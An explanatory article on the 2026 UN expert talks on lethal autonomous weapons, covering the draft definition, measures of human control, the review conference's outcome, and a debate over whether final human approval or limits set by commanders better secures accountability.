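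The text covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It excludes a weapon that attacks a particular formation chosen by people, but includes one that attacks a category of target and itself identifies which objects belong to that category. A weapon therefore still meets the definition if a human chooses the type of target, as an earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), stated explicitly.

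A definition based on capability could cover a lot of equipment. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a sensor might count as part of a weapon just because it can feed data into an attack. In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so lawyers may not know in advance what to review.

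The draft before the final week listed practical measures for human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises them as oversight by a responsible chain of command, a rule that only people may change the mission, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on such things as time, space, target type and number of engagements. All of these can apply to a weapon that attacks without approval. Turkey stated for the record that, in its view, the text does not require constant direct human control.

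Delegates spent part of the last week arguing over whether to change the draft's "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", the wording in the final text. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a Korean account by a campaigner who attended, reports Egypt's objection that putting control first might let an army comply just by fitting safety devices. The United States favoured the change, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland and Norway then won an extra sentence requiring that, however control is exercised, people judge what measures the law demands and carry them out. This addition is useful because someone still has to think about which limits a safety monitor should enforce.

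The final version also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Predictability matters more when people set limits before launch instead of approving each attack, because nobody checks the attacks individually.

The text then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. The members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The members did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*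 (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

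### Does it matter who clicks last?

In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, the retired US general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, warn against reducing human responsibility to "who clicks last". They imagine a commander who authorises attacks on armoured vehicles for one hour and sets the boundaries, confidence thresholds and conditions for breaking off an attack. They think that commander may exercise better judgement than an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to approve a shot.

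Their evidence includes a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. A young soldier who identified 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. These were different tests, and they do not show how well either would do against an enemy who hides or disguises vehicles. An algorithm may also examine far more objects than a gunner does, so it can make more mistakes in total despite a lower error rate. At 98.8 percent accuracy, it would get 120 out of 10,000 objects wrong.

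Their stronger argument is that requiring a person's final approval can reassure lawmakers and distract them from the earlier decisions that shaped the attack. They still want the strongest requirements for direct human review where a weapon operates among civilians or selects people as targets. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people altogether, so the two sides disagree more about attacks on tanks in open country than about the most dangerous cases.

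Supporters of a strict approval rule can reply that it is at least possible to enforce, because a log can record whether somebody approved a strike. Whether a commander exercised "appropriate" judgment is a matter of opinion, usually that of the commander's own side. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting to prepare for the November conference, Russia wanted each state to decide the form of human control for itself. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

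That is a good argument against vague rules, but rules about earlier decisions can be precise. An investigator can check whether a drone attacked outside its area, after its allotted hour or more often than its orders allowed. A law could require a named officer to record when somebody last checked the area for civilians. In one respect, these records are better evidence than a log entry showing only that someone approved the attack.

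Rival states would struggle to verify either an approval gate or a time limit, because each is a few lines of software that an army could delete the night before a battle. Physical limits are harder to remove quickly. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search a valley all day, whatever its software allows.
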